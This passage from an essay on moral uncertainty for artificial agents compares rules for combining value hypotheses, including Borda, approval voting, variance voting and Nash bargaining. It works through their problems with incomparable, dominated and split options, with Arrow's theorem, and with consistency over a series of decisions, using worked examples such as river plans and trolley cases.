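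The view that has gained credence ranks no strike above the factory, so the set changes in its favour. But three of the four options remain, and Jane must choose one. Any fixed rule for choosing would be a Condorcet method that selects a single option, so Moulin's proof would apply to it. In the hiring case, all three candidates are uncovered, and the extra credence in the view that favours the young man makes no difference. In the river case, A beats both other plans, so the uncovered set contains only A, which Borda also selects.

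The uncovered set is more faithful to what ordinal hypotheses contain, but it helps an agent less when it has to act. An agent could use it to exclude options and then use Borda scores to choose among the rest. It would then know which part of its choice rested on pairwise comparisons alone and which part required equal weights. However, the combined rule would again be a Condorcet method and could violate Updating Consistency.

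### Options that a hypothesis does not compare

So far every hypothesis has ranked all the options. Some moral views leave pairs of options unranked because they provide no way to compare them, which is different from ranking them as equally good. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, a river's beauty and its fish both have value, but there is no way to weigh one against the other. Plan P preserves the beauty, plan P+ preserves slightly more of it and is no worse for the fish, and plan Q preserves the fish instead. The hypothesis ranks P+ above P but does not rank Q against either.

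Suppose we extend the Borda count by scoring each option as the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. P+ then scores 1, Q scores 0 and P scores −1. The agent treats Q as better than P and worse than P+, though the hypothesis supports neither comparison. This happens because the method scores incomparable options as if they were tied, which turns an incomplete ranking into a complete one.

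The standard method in voting theory has a similar result. As *Most Expected Winner* (2023) explains, voting rules require complete rankings, so the usual solution is to replace an incomplete ranking with every complete ranking compatible with it. Here there are three, with Q first, second or last. On average, P+ beats 1.67 options, Q beats 1 and P beats 0.33, so Q is again strictly in the middle. This method makes sense for a voter who has a complete ranking but left part of the ballot blank, but less sense for a hypothesis on which there is no fact about which option is better.

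An incomplete ranking can also reduce a hypothesis's influence. A strict ranking of three options gives scores from 2 to −2, but this hypothesis's scores range only from 1 to −1, so with the same credence it has half the effect on the choice between its best and worst plans. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, study how to weight voters when the weight depends only on how many pairs each voter ranks. They prove that rules satisfying a limited form of majority rule must give every voter the same weight. An agent could restore the lost influence by doubling the hypothesis's scores, but this would also double the invented gap between P+ and Q.

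*Approval voting* avoids these problems because it requires less information from each hypothesis. Each hypothesis approves or disapproves of each option, and the agent chooses the option whose approving hypotheses have the most total credence. If a hypothesis approves every option that it doesn't rank below another, it approves P+ and Q and disapproves of P, without having to compare P+ and Q. The rule also works for hypotheses that only sort acts into permissible and impermissible. Tarsney thinks this distinction may be the one thing all moral theories share, since the purpose of a moral theory is to guide choice.

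But if hypotheses approve only of their top options, approval voting is the same as My Favourite Option. In Julia's case it would select the guilty verdict again. A lower standard for approval would help, since every view might find a retrial acceptable, giving that option the support of her entire credence. However, a ranking doesn't specify where to set that standard, so the agent's designer would have to find it elsewhere in the hypothesis or make it up. Approval voting is therefore most convincing for hypotheses that already distinguish acceptable from unacceptable options.

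### Combining different kinds of hypothesis

For an agent whose hypotheses are of several kinds, MacAskill and colleagues describe a natural way to combine them in stages.

1. Merge the hypotheses that share a unit by taking their credence-weighted sum. Give the result their combined credence.
2. Combine this with the other cardinal hypotheses by variance voting, which rescales each hypothesis so that its utilities have the same variance over the options, and then adds them, weighted by credence.
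3. Combine the result with the ordinal hypotheses by the Borda rule.

They reject this procedure because it violates Updating Consistency. In their example, an ordinal hypothesis with credence 4/9 ranks option X above Y and Y above Z. Two cardinal hypotheses share a unit. One has credence 2/9 and assigns 20, 10 and 0 to X, Y and Z, while the other has credence 3/9 and assigns 0, 10 and 20. The first stage merges these two into a single hypothesis that ranks Z first and has credence 5/9, so Z wins. If the agent then gives up the hypothesis with credence 2/9, the ordinal hypothesis has credence 4/7 and X wins, even though the abandoned hypothesis also ranked X first.

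This happens because the merged hypothesis votes as a block. Its members largely cancel each other out, but the Borda rule at the last stage still weights the block's vote by their full combined credence.

MacAskill and his co-authors "very tentatively" endorse a one-step method instead. It converts each ordinal ranking into Borda scores and rescales all the hypotheses to have the same variance. Hypotheses that share a unit are rescaled together, which preserves the relative sizes of their utilities. The agent then maximizes the credence-weighted sum. In the example, X now gets 4/9 support from the ordinal hypothesis and 2/9 from the cardinal hypothesis that favours it, while Z gets 3/9. X wins both before and after the change.

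Tarsney shows that this does not solve the problem in general. We can replace the two cardinal hypotheses with one cardinal hypothesis and uncertainty about a fact. The hypothesis assigns 20, 10 and 0 if the fact holds, and 0, 10 and 20 otherwise. If an agent first averages over the facts and then rescales, the same reversal occurs. MacAskill and colleagues respond that the agent should average over facts and hypotheses in a single step. They accept the drawback that the agent then ignores what any hypothesis implies about how to act under risk.

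Another example from Tarsney involves no uncertainty about facts. Two hypotheses share a unit, and both assign 1 to X and 0 to Y. The first has credence 0.3 and assigns minus a billion to Z, while the second has credence 0.4 and assigns 0 to Z. A third hypothesis has credence 0.3, shares no unit with the others, and assigns 1 to Y and 0 to X and Z. The loss from Z inflates the shared variance, so after rescaling the first two hypotheses have almost no influence over the choice between X and Y, and Y wins. If the agent gives up the first hypothesis, X wins, even though that hypothesis prefers X to Y.

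Tarsney concludes that hardly any plausible rule will satisfy Updating Consistency in every case. This weakens the argument against Condorcet methods but doesn't remove it, because when every hypothesis ranks all the options without ties and the facts are certain, Borda satisfies the condition and Condorcet methods do not.

Tarsney also doubts that one-step methods can be extended to every kind of hypothesis an agent might have. Some moral theories involve infinite values, some have several dimensions of value with strict priority between them, and some only distinguish permissible from impermissible acts. Commonsense morality may combine several of these structures. Converting them all into comparable numbers would require a different device for each. Using only the distinction between permissible and impermissible, which all hypotheses share, discards too much information. In his example,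 two hypotheses share a unit and have credence 0.49 each. The first prefers one option by 1 unit, and the second prefers the other by 100. An ordinal hypothesis with credence 0.02 agrees with the first, so the first option wins if the agent ignores the units.

He tentatively prefers a two-stage method. The agent first groups the hypotheses by the rule that makes the best use of what they contain, and applies that rule within each group. The agent then combines the results using a rule that all the hypotheses can support, such as My Favourite Option. In his example, Betty must decide whether to kill an innocent truck driver to save five people. Killing him would also destroy the priceless works of art in his truck.

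| Hypothesis | Credence | Kill | Don't kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain matter | 0.3 | −30 | −100 |
| Art matters as well | 0.3 | −230 | −100 |
| Duty permits only killing | 0.25 | permissible | impermissible |
| Duty forbids killing | 0.15 | impermissible | permissible |

If Betty used My Favourite Option from the start, killing would win by 0.55 to 0.45. In the two-stage method, she first adds up the weighted values from the two cardinal hypotheses, which share a unit. The totals are −78 for killing and −60 for not killing, so the group's full credence of 0.6 counts against killing. At the second stage, not killing wins by 0.75 to 0.25.

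The second stage has the same weakness as the staged procedure that MacAskill and his co-authors reject. A group with more than half the credence always determines the result, even if the hypotheses in it are almost evenly divided. Tarsney accepts the resulting violations of Updating Consistency because he thinks the alternatives violate it too.

When the wildlife hypothesis in the river case is ordinal, the two methods choose different plans. The one-step method selects plan B, with a total of 0.18 against 0.02 for A and −0.19 for C. Tarsney's two-stage method puts the two hypotheses in different groups, so its second stage compares 0.55 for A with 0.45 for C, and A wins. The one-step method takes into account that B keeps 70 per cent of the farm output, but it treats B as exactly halfway between A and C for wildlife, an assumption that nothing in the wildlife hypothesis supports. The two-stage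 method avoids that assumption but ignores the 70 per cent figure, even though the farm hypothesis includes it.

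## What happens when options are added, removed or split?

An option's Borda score depends on how many other options it beats, and relative utilitarianism rescales each hypothesis's utilities using its best and worst available options. Under both rules, adding or removing an option that the agent would never choose can change which of the others it chooses.

Suppose engineers propose plan F for the river. It would permanently flood the fields to make a wetland. F is worth −50 under the farm hypothesis and 0.8 under the wildlife hypothesis, so it is dominated by plan C, which is worth 0 and 1. The credences in the two hypotheses are still 0.55 and 0.45, respectively.

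| Rule | Choice from A, B, C | Choice from A, B, C, F |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, original units | A | A |
| Random dictatorship | 55% A, 45% C | 55% A, 45% C |
| Borda | A | C |
| Relative utilitarianism over the menu | B | C |
| Variance voting over the menu | B | C |
| Nash, worst available levels as disagreement point | B | C |
| Nash, worst levels on the Pareto frontier | B | B |

Plan F ranks last under the farm hypothesis, so A, B and C each gain a point for beating it. Under the wildlife hypothesis it ranks below C and above B, so only C gains a point. The Borda scores become 1.65 for A, 1.55 for B, 1.9 for C and 0.9 for F. Plan C had the lowest score of the original three and now has the highest, although the order of A, B and C is unchanged under both hypotheses.

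The cardinal rules switch to C for a different reason. Plan F stretches the farm scale, so the distance from C to A, once the full range, is now a sixth of it. Relative utilitarianism gives totals of 0.55 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.91 for C. Nash bargaining with the worst available levels as the disagreement point moves towards wildlife, as it did with plan D, but F is so much worse for farms than D that the choice moves all the way to C.

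### Arrow's theorem

Some sensitivity of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous theorem about groups of voters, published in 1951. Applied to an agent with several hypotheses and at least three options, it shows that no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- Whatever the hypotheses' rankings, the agent's own ranking is complete and transitive.
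- If every hypothesis ranks x above y, so does the agent.
- The agent's ranking of x and y depends only on how the hypotheses rank those two. This is *Arrow's independence*.
- No single hypothesis is a dictator, meaning that the agent always adopts its strict rankings whatever the others imply.

An agent with fixed credences that always follows its most credible hypothesis violates only the last condition. Comparing options in pairs by credence satisfies Arrow's independence, but it can produce a cycle, as in the hiring case.

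Arrow's independence condition concerns changes in the rankings while the menu stays the same, whereas contraction consistency concerns changes in the menu while the rankings stay the same. Suppose only A, B and C are available, and new measurements show that B would be even worse for farms than C. Plan C's Borda score rises from 0.9 to 1.45 and A's stays at 1.1, so C now wins. This violates Arrow's condition, because neither hypothesis has changed its ranking of A and C. Borda also violates contraction consistency, since removing F makes the agent switch from C back to A.

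Cardinal utilities contain more information than rankings, but using them doesn't avoid the theorem if the hypotheses have no common unit. Amartya Sen showed this in 1970, and Peitler and Schlag cite several later proofs. On the farm hypothesis, A and C are worth 10 and 0, but we could equally write 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 3. If we look only at these two plans, we can therefore conclude only that A is better. To give the size of the difference any meaning, we have to compare it with another difference. That requires a third option, which Arrow's independence condition doesn't let us use.

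So a scale-invariant rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must let third options affect how it ranks a pair. Nehring also treats dependence on context as unavoidable given Arrow's theorem. Which third options should count, and how much, remains open. Nash bargaining with a disagreement point fixed in advance uses only one, the disagreement point itself, and satisfies contraction consistency but not Arrow's independence. If the agent instead calculates the disagreement point from the menu, many more options can affect the ranking.

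### Keeping dominated options out

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think dominated options, at least, should not count. In their example, Abdullah runs a philanthropic grant programme and has four applications. He is unsure whether utilitarianism should include all sentient creatures or only humans.

| Application | All sentient creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
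| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

They find it very plausible that Abdullah should choose among the first three applications as if nobody had proposed the rat experiments. But if he has equal credence in the two views and uses Nash bargaining with the worst available levels as the disagreement point, he funds disease eradication when there are three applications and cash transfers when there are four. He makes the same switch if he uses relative utilitarianism over the menu.

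Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore propose a weaker condition than contraction consistency, which requires only that removing dominated options not change the choice as long as the Pareto frontier stays the same. Nash bargaining satisfies this condition if the disagreement point consists of each hypothesis's worst utility level on the frontier. Rules that rescale utilities satisfy it if they measure the spread of each hypothesis's utilities only on the frontier. They conclude that neither approach has much advantage over the other on this issue.

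This repair is fragile, because a small change in an option's value can put it on the frontier. If plan F were worth 1.01 for wildlife instead of 0.8, nothing would dominate it. The worst farm level on the frontier would then be −50, and both Nash bargaining and relative utilitarianism would again switch from B to C. Yet an improvement of 0.01 for wildlife hardly makes it more reasonable to use a ruinous plan to set the scale for farms.

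Borda has a more serious problem with dominated options. Nehring points out that adding enough of them, suitably chosen, can make any undominated option win. Suppose we add many slightly worse versions of an undominated option x, placing them just below x in every hypothesis's ranking. Option x beats them all on every hypothesis. Any rival y beats them only on the hypotheses that rank y above x, and at least one hypothesis ranks x above y because x is undominated. Each new version therefore gives x more points than y, so x wins once enough are added.

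When there are initially only two options, a hypothesis with credence 0.01 needs 99 added inferior versions of its favourite to defeat one with credence 0.99. In the river example, adding a single dominated plan, a badly built version of B worth 1 for farms and 0.2 for wildlife, raises B's score to 2.0, ahead of 1.65 for A and 1.35 for C.

Extra options give no reason to change the choice if anyone could have predicted how each voter would rank them. Nehring's example is variants that result from throwing away a few pennies. If the options are known only by their labels, beating many of them might be slight evidence in an option's favour, but he doubts that it could justify overturning any majority, however large.

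His remedy uses the version of Borda that adds up an option's leads over the others. The agent can give zero weight to comparisons with a dominated option. One way is to weight each comparison by the credence that the opposing option is best. In the river case, comparisons with A then get a weight of 0.55, those with C get 0.45, and those with B or F get zero, so A wins with or without F.

A drawback of this, as Nehring shows, is that moving an option up in a ranking can make it lose. Suppose the agent has credence 0.52 in a hypothesis that ranks the plans A, B, C, credence 0.2 in one that ranks them B, C, A, and credence 0.28 in one that ranks them C, B, A. Plan B wins, mainly because it has a large lead over C. If B moves up to first place in the last ranking, C is no longer best on any hypothesis, so B's lead over C stops counting and A wins. Nehring accepts this, because a change in the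 rankings can also change which comparisons are worth making. It is still odd that B loses when its support has only increased.

### Splitting an option

The set of options also depends on how finely someone describes them. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Sophie, who sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man in front of it.

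| Moral view | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.4 | switch, push, nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 0.3 | nothing, then switch and push tied |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 0.3 | nothing, switch, push |

Under the Borda count that allows for ties, flicking the switch scores 0.5, doing nothing 0.4 and pushing −0.9. If Sophie can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with the same result, each way of flicking it scores 0.5, but doing nothing rises to 0.6 and wins. Splitting one option into two equivalent ones therefore changes what she should do under this rule.

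Variance voting has the same problem, because repeating an outcome changes the average and variance of each hypothesis's utilities. Exact copies don't affect Nash bargaining or relative utilitarianism, because they leave each hypothesis's attainable utilities and their range unchanged.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, or *measure* in mathematical terms. Drinking tea tomorrow, for example, is a larger option than drinking tea with one's left hand at three o'clock tomorrow because it covers more possibilities, as MacAskill explained to Muehlhauser (2014) in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*. The sizes of all the options add up to 1, and when an option splits, its parts share its size. An option's Borda score under a hypothesis is then the total size of the options the hypothesis ranks below it minus the total size of those it ranks above it.

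If each of Sophie's original options has size 1/3, the switch scores 0.167, doing nothing 0.133 and pushing −0.3. Splitting the switch option into two parts of size 1/6 each leaves every score the same. The sizes can also serve as weights when calculating a variance, and they allow for infinitely many options because their total is still 1.

Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep the result from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. Sophie's case supports him. By our calculation, flicking the switch beats doing nothing only if *pushing the man* takes up more than two-sevenths of the space of options. If an option's size depends on how many ways there are to carry it out, a longer bridge with more places to push from could make it right to flick the switch. Giving every option the same size would avoid this but bring back the original problem.

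A measure also does little to limit the effect of dominated options unless someone assigns them a small size. In the river case, if A, B and C are equally large, C replaces A as the winner once F is more than four-ninths the size of each. Neither hypothesis determines what size to assign to a plan to flood the fields.

Nehring suggests finding the copies from the rankings instead. He treats a group of options as *clones* if no option outside the group comes between them in any ranking, and he would make a group's members share its weight. This identifies the two ways of flicking the switch as clones without any measure. But the test also counts B and C as clones in the original river case, because A is above both on one hypothesis and below both on the other. Few people would call a compromise and a plan that gives the fields no water two versions of the same thing.

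### The menu or everything conceivable?

Peitler and Schlag look for the least that one must give up to escape Arrow's problem. They start from five conditions, stated here for hypotheses instead of people:

1. The agent's ranking of options and lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The agent respects unanimity.
3. Swapping the preferences of two hypotheses makes no difference.
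4. Preferences about options outside the menu make no difference to the ranking of options on it.
5. Removing an option from the menu does not change the ranking of the others.

No rule satisfies all five. The last two together imply Arrow's independence, and Peitler and Schlag prefer to weaken one of them. They call an option *comparable* to a set of others if, on each hypothesis, some lottery over the others is exactly as good as that option. The lottery may differ between hypotheses, so the option only has to be no worse than the worst of the others and no better than the best of them on each hypothesis.

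If condition 5 applies only to the removal of comparable options, the only remaining rule is to rescale each hypothesis from 0 to 1 over the menu and add the rescaled values. If the agent instead weakens condition 4 in a similar way and keeps condition 5, it must rescale over all possible options. Both results assume at least 2n + 4 possible options, where n is the number of hypotheses.

The proof of the menu version starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which requires a weighted sum. To find the weights, Peitler and Schlag imagine options that are each best for one party and worst for all the others, and show that the conditions require indifference between them. Adding these options to the real menu changes nothing, because they are comparable to the options already there. Only equal weights on utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 produce this indifference.

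Condition 3 gives every hypothesis equal weight, but we can handle unequal credences by dividing the river hypotheses into twenty equally credible ones, as before. The theorems then apply only if there are at least 44 possible options.

The river plans show what the weaker condition protects against. The badly built version of B lies within the range of A, B and C on both hypotheses, so adding it does not affect the menu version, although it changes the Borda winner. Adding plan F does affect the menu version, because F lies far outside the farm range. If the agent rescales over all possible options and F is one of them, it chooses C whether or not F is on the menu. This removes the reversal, but only because F now affects the choice even when it is not on the menu.

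Peitler and Schlag argue that such context should count. In an example from Pearce, a planner must choose between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer the first, but it is plainly the wrong choice. We can see how little the extra toy matters by considering other possible outcomes, such as one in which one of those four children dies.

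This argument applies well to hypotheses. When only A and C are available, rules based only on the menu provide no way to determine whether the difference between them is trivial or grave on either hypothesis. Rescaling over all possible options does provide one. If farm levels could be as low as −50, the difference between A and C is small relative to the full range of farm levels, and C wins by 0.91 to 0.55. The same approach could give weight to the high stakes that Nash bargaining left out of the choice about eating meat.

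One argument for letting the choice between two options depend on what else is available uses an example of Sen's. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. The example is less persuasive for value hypotheses, because a hypothesis on which politeness matters can treat taking the last apple as a different act from taking one of two, and assign it a low utility. The agent's rule for combining hypotheses then doesn't also need to depend on the menu.

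Using all possible options requires deciding which ones are possible, which is difficult. Suppose the best farm level is 10 and wildlife levels run from 0 to 1. With A, B and C on the menu, the agent chooses B if the worst possible farm level is above about −18.5, and C if it is lower. Sometimes the setting provides natural limits. In one of Peitler and Schlag's applications, a firm sets prices at or above its costs, which limits what can happen to its customers. An agent with a wide range of tasks has no such limits. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that the choice should not depend on whether a list of "all possible" options includes some dominated option, just as it should not depend on the menu.

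MacAskill and colleagues also consider whether Borda and variance voting should score options against only the menu or against every conceivable option, and they tentatively prefer the menu. The alternative would require an agent to know roughly where an option ranks among all conceivable options, and they doubt that anyone could know this. MacAskill gave Muehlhauser an example in which one ordinal hypothesis, with credence 0.99, prefers option A to option B, and another, with credence 0.01, prefers B to A. If A and B are close together in the first hypothesis's ranking of every conceivable option and very far apart in the second's, B can win. He thought this attributed to the hypotheses a strength of preference that they do not contain.

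Borda violates contraction consistency when it scores options using only the menu. In the hiring case, the young man wins if the single mother stays, but if she withdraws, the graduate beats him by 0.6 to 0.4. MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious this is, and say it would be reasonable to reject the menu version because of it. Sen found that letting the choice depend on the menu does not avoid Arrow's result if the agent must still rank each pair of options using only the hypotheses' views of that pair.

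Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining and the other version for policy, where a government decides on many proposals one at a time. They warn against letting a planner choose the relevant context separately for each decision, because then "almost any social choice can be justified".

### When the agent generates its own options

In an election, someone sets the list of candidates before the vote. A planning agent usually has to generate its own candidate plans, so its options depend on how it searches. If it generates a hundred small variations on plan C and only a few on plan A, Borda may select C because the agent searched more around C. The choice may also change as the search continues, even if the agent finds no better plan. Ecoffet and Lehman tested a related problem in learning agents by adding a "doomsday" option (described later).

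MacAskill's interview with Muehlhauser includes the example of someone who prefers blueberry ice cream to strawberry, but switches to strawberry on learning that the restaurant also has chocolate. They would have a reason to spend resources finding out whether chocolate is available, even though they know they would not order it. MacAskill thinks this is irrational, but also that any voting method with the other essential properties will sometimes behave this way. An artificial agent that chose this way might have to spend computing time on plans it already knows to be bad.

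If the hypotheses are cardinal, the designer can avoid most of these effects by fixing the scale before the search begins. Under Nash bargaining with a fixed disagreement point, a new plan changes the choice only if the agent then selects that plan or a lottery that includes it. The same is true of relative utilitarianism over a fixed reference range, apart from ties. The designer must defend the fixed point or range, but only once, and without knowing which plans the agent will find.

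Ordinal hypotheses have no such scale, but the agent can discard dominated plans before counting. This solves the problem completely if there are only two hypotheses and neither contains ties, because they then rank the remaining plans in exactly opposite orders, and Borda follows the more credible hypothesis however many plans remain. With three or more hypotheses, discarding dominated plans is not enough. No plan dominates Sophie's second way of flicking the switch, so the agent would also have to recognize it as a copy of the first.

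## Do these rules stay consistent over a series of decisions?

An agent that applies one of these rules separately to each decision can make a series of choices that is worse, on every hypothesis, than another series it could have chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. One is whether to kill one person or let two die, and the other is whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction.

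Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. On the utilitarian view, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, but giving money to prevent extinction rather than to homeless people matters far more. On the commonsense view, giving to homeless people is slightly better, but not killing matters far more. The table gives the value of each pair of choices, with the utilitarian value first.

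| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

### One bargain or two?

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, with the worst available levels as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is to toss a fair coin each time, as it was for other two-option conflicts. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected value is 0 on both views. If she bargains over the four combinations together, with the worst levels on the Pareto frontier as the disagreement point, the solution is to let two die and give the money to preventing extinction, which is worth 9 on both views.

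The joint bargain is better because it takes account of how much each choice matters compared with the other. On the utilitarian view, the donation matters 19 times as much as the killing, and on the commonsense view the ratio is reversed. These comparisons need no common unit, but Jenny can't make them if she considers one choice at a time. Separate and joint bargains still give very different results when her credences are unequal. With credence 0.94 in utilitarianism, she would kill with 94 per cent probability if she bargained separately, but never if she bargained jointly.

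The scope of the bargain therefore matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the widest scope, which covers everything the agent will ever decide, as the most fundamental but also completely impractical. Ten unrelated yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. The agent would also need to predict which choices it will face, and today's decision would depend on those predictions. Any narrower scope is somewhat arbitrary, so they think a rule should give much the same advice for a wide variety of scopes, which Nash bargaining fails to do.

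They say that expected utility over hypotheses avoids this problem if all the hypotheses treat the choices as separable, so that the value of one doesn't depend on the other. That is true if the exchange rate between hypotheses is fixed, but not for relative utilitarianism over the menu, which sets a new rate for every menu. Under this rule, with credence 0.55 in utilitarianism, Jenny should kill one and prevent extinction if she makes the two choices separately, but let two die and prevent extinction if she makes them jointly. Borda gives the same two answers. The scope problem is therefore an objection to menu-based rules in general, including some versions of the approach that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer to bargaining.

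### Before or after the coin

Timing can matter even if the agent will make only one choice. Suppose two hypotheses have equal credence and the disagreement point is (0, 0). A fair coin will decide whether the agent sets the odds between (1, 0) and (0, 1) or between (3, 0) and (0, 1).

| When the agent bargains | If the menu is (1, 0), (0, 1) | If the menu is (3, 0), (0, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
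| After the coin | even lottery: (0.5, 0.5) | even lottery: (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Before the coin | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |

Before the coin lands, the agent can plan to favour hypothesis 1 when more is at stake on it and hypothesis 2 otherwise. This plan raises the expected level on hypothesis 1 by half without lowering it on hypothesis 2. But if the agent bargains afresh after the coin lands, it will abandon this better plan and draw lots on either menu.

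Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a group whose choices satisfy Pareto optimality and linearity must maximize a sum of utilities with fixed weights. Linearity requires the group to expect the same result whether it chooses before or after learning how an uncertainty turns out. Applied to hypotheses, this means that a scale-invariant rule must either depend on timing or sometimes select a dominated plan, unless it always follows the same hypothesis. Random dictatorship is consistent because it gives (1, 0.5) whenever the agent applies it, but it selects the worse plan.

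Choosing early is not always better on every hypothesis. Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, a weaker condition under which choosing early is at least as good on every hypothesis. Together with Pareto optimality and contraction consistency, concavity allows only utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Nash bargaining is neither, so it violates concavity. Suppose the coin decides whether the agent divides the odds over (1, 0) and (0, 1), as before, or receives (1, 0). Bargaining after the coin toss gives (0.75, 0.25) on average. Bargaining before it gives (0.5, 0.5), because the bargain compensates hypothesis 2 for the case in which it can gain nothing. Hypothesis 1 does worse under early bargaining, so the agent needs a reason to bargain early that does not rely on unanimity.

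One could instead make the plan match what the agent will later do. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, considers a society of two people that faces a 5 per cent risk of disaster and wants to maximize the lower of their utilities. Its best plan gives them expected utilities of 525 and 970. If the disaster happens, however, sticking to the plan would give them 1,000 and 400, while redistributing would give them 500 each, so the society redistributes.

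The agent can avoid this reversal by finding the lower utility in each possible outcome and then averaging. But then one of the plans it may select gives both people 500, which is worse for both than the abandoned plan. The same repair makes Nash bargaining consistent in the first coin example, but only because the agent chooses the dominated plan from the start. If it averages the logarithms of the gains over the two menus, it will plan to draw lots on both and will stick to that plan.

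### When the news changes the credences

In the coin example, the agent learned a fact about its options. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) considers an agent that learns something about which hypothesis is correct. He had earlier co-written a defence of acting on the most credible theory, but here he argues that this rule, like others that avoid comparisons between theories, can lead to choices that every theory rates as worse.

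Suppose an agent has equal credence in two hypotheses and knows that a new philosophical argument will soon favour one of them. Its credence in that hypothesis will rise to 0.6. The agent will then choose between a one-sided option and a compromise, whose values are given below.

| Option | If the argument favours hypothesis 1 | If it favours hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | (5, 1) | (1, 5) |
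| Compromise | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

The objection has four steps:

1. After the news, the agent has only two options, so without a common unit it can't take the stakes into account. Borda, variance voting and relative utilitarianism over the menu all follow the more credible hypothesis, so the agent will take the one-sided option whatever the news is.
2. If hypothesis 1 is correct, the argument is more likely to favour it. The joint probability that hypothesis 1 is correct and the argument favours it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the prior credence of 0.5 gives 0.6.
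3. On hypothesis 1, the expected value of always taking the one-sided option is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on hypothesis 2.
4. Always taking the compromise is worth 4 on both.

The result holds whenever the credence in the favoured hypothesis ends up between 0.5 and 0.75. Nash bargaining has the same problem, though Gustafsson does not discuss it. With the worst available levels as the disagreement point, the agent takes the one-sided option with probability 0.6 and the compromise otherwise. This policy is worth 3.64 on both hypotheses, still less than 4.

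One might object to the second step, since reading an argument doesn't change which hypothesis is correct. But if we use the unconditional probability of one half instead of 0.6, always taking the one-sided option is worth only 3, so the agent does even worse. Gustafsson defends the conditional probabilities on the grounds that the unconditional ones would also count against maximising expected utility. In his example, news raises the agent's credence in one theory to three-quarters. The agent can then choose an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, or an option worth 2 and 6 respectively. The first option has the higher expected utility, 4 against 3, and choosing it is a sensible response to the news, but a calculation that ignores the link between the news and which theory is true would rank the second option higher.

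Gustafsson also gives a second version that may seem less contrived, because an independent coin toss, rather than the news, determines which options are available. The one-sided option is worth either (7, 1) or (1, 7), depending on the toss, and the compromise is worth 6 on both hypotheses. An agent that follows the more credible hypothesis takes the one-sided option only when that hypothesis favours it. With the same change in credence, this policy has an expected value of 5.3 on each hypothesis, so the agent would still do better on both by always taking the compromise.

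Any fixed exchange rate solves the problem, even an arbitrary one. Suppose one unit on hypothesis 2 counts as k units on hypothesis 1. If the news favours hypothesis 1, the one-sided option gains 0.6 × 1 and loses 0.4 × 3k, so the agent takes it only if k is below 0.5. If the news favours hypothesis 2, the agent takes it only if k is above 2. An agent with a fixed rate therefore takes the one-sided option in at most one of the two cases.

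Gustafsson concludes that expected utility over hypotheses may still be the best approach, although he thinks the exchange rate between them is arbitrary. He thinks a universal scale of moral value would not help, because the usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to prefer one version to another that assigns twice as much value to everything. He also mentions the possibility that rationality requires certainty about morality, but admits that this would not help anyone who is uncertain.

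### Committing to a policy

An agent could avoid these losses by choosing a policy at the start and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. In Gustafsson's case, the agent would plan to take the compromise and would then take it whatever the news. Trades over time also need commitment. If the banker in the earlier example gives this year's whole budget to malaria nets but returns to proportional shares next year, the future hypothesis ends up with 620, less than the 660 it would have had without the trade. Its representative would refuse the trade unless the banker could bind herself to spend next year's budget on climate research.

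Gustafsson's first objection to resolute choice is that a conscientious agent should not ignore new moral evidence. But a policy can specify how to respond to evidence, which weakens the objection. If the news would raise the credence in one hypothesis to 0.9 instead of 0.6, always taking the one-sided option would be worth 4.6 on both hypotheses, so an agent bargaining over policies would plan to follow the news. At 0.6, it plans to compromise because the evidence is too weak to justify the risk.

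His second objection is that nothing makes the starting point special. Even after the agent learns the news, its plan depends on what it would have done if the news had been different, and he finds it implausible that options it can no longer reach should matter. The earlier example of the court order raised the same difficulty. Deployment is a convenient time to fix an artificial agent's policy, but that doesn't explain why credences held then should determine decisions made years later.

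Committing to a bargained policy is close to maximizing expected utility. On any menu, the Nash choice maximizes a weighted sum of the hypotheses' utilities, where each weight is the credence in a hypothesis divided by that hypothesis's gain. When the options are whole policies, each gain is an average over everything that might happen, so it doesn't change as events unfold. The agent can therefore bargain once and use each hypothesis's gain under the chosen policy as that hypothesis's unit of utility. With those units and its current credences, it can make every later decision by maximizing expected utility.

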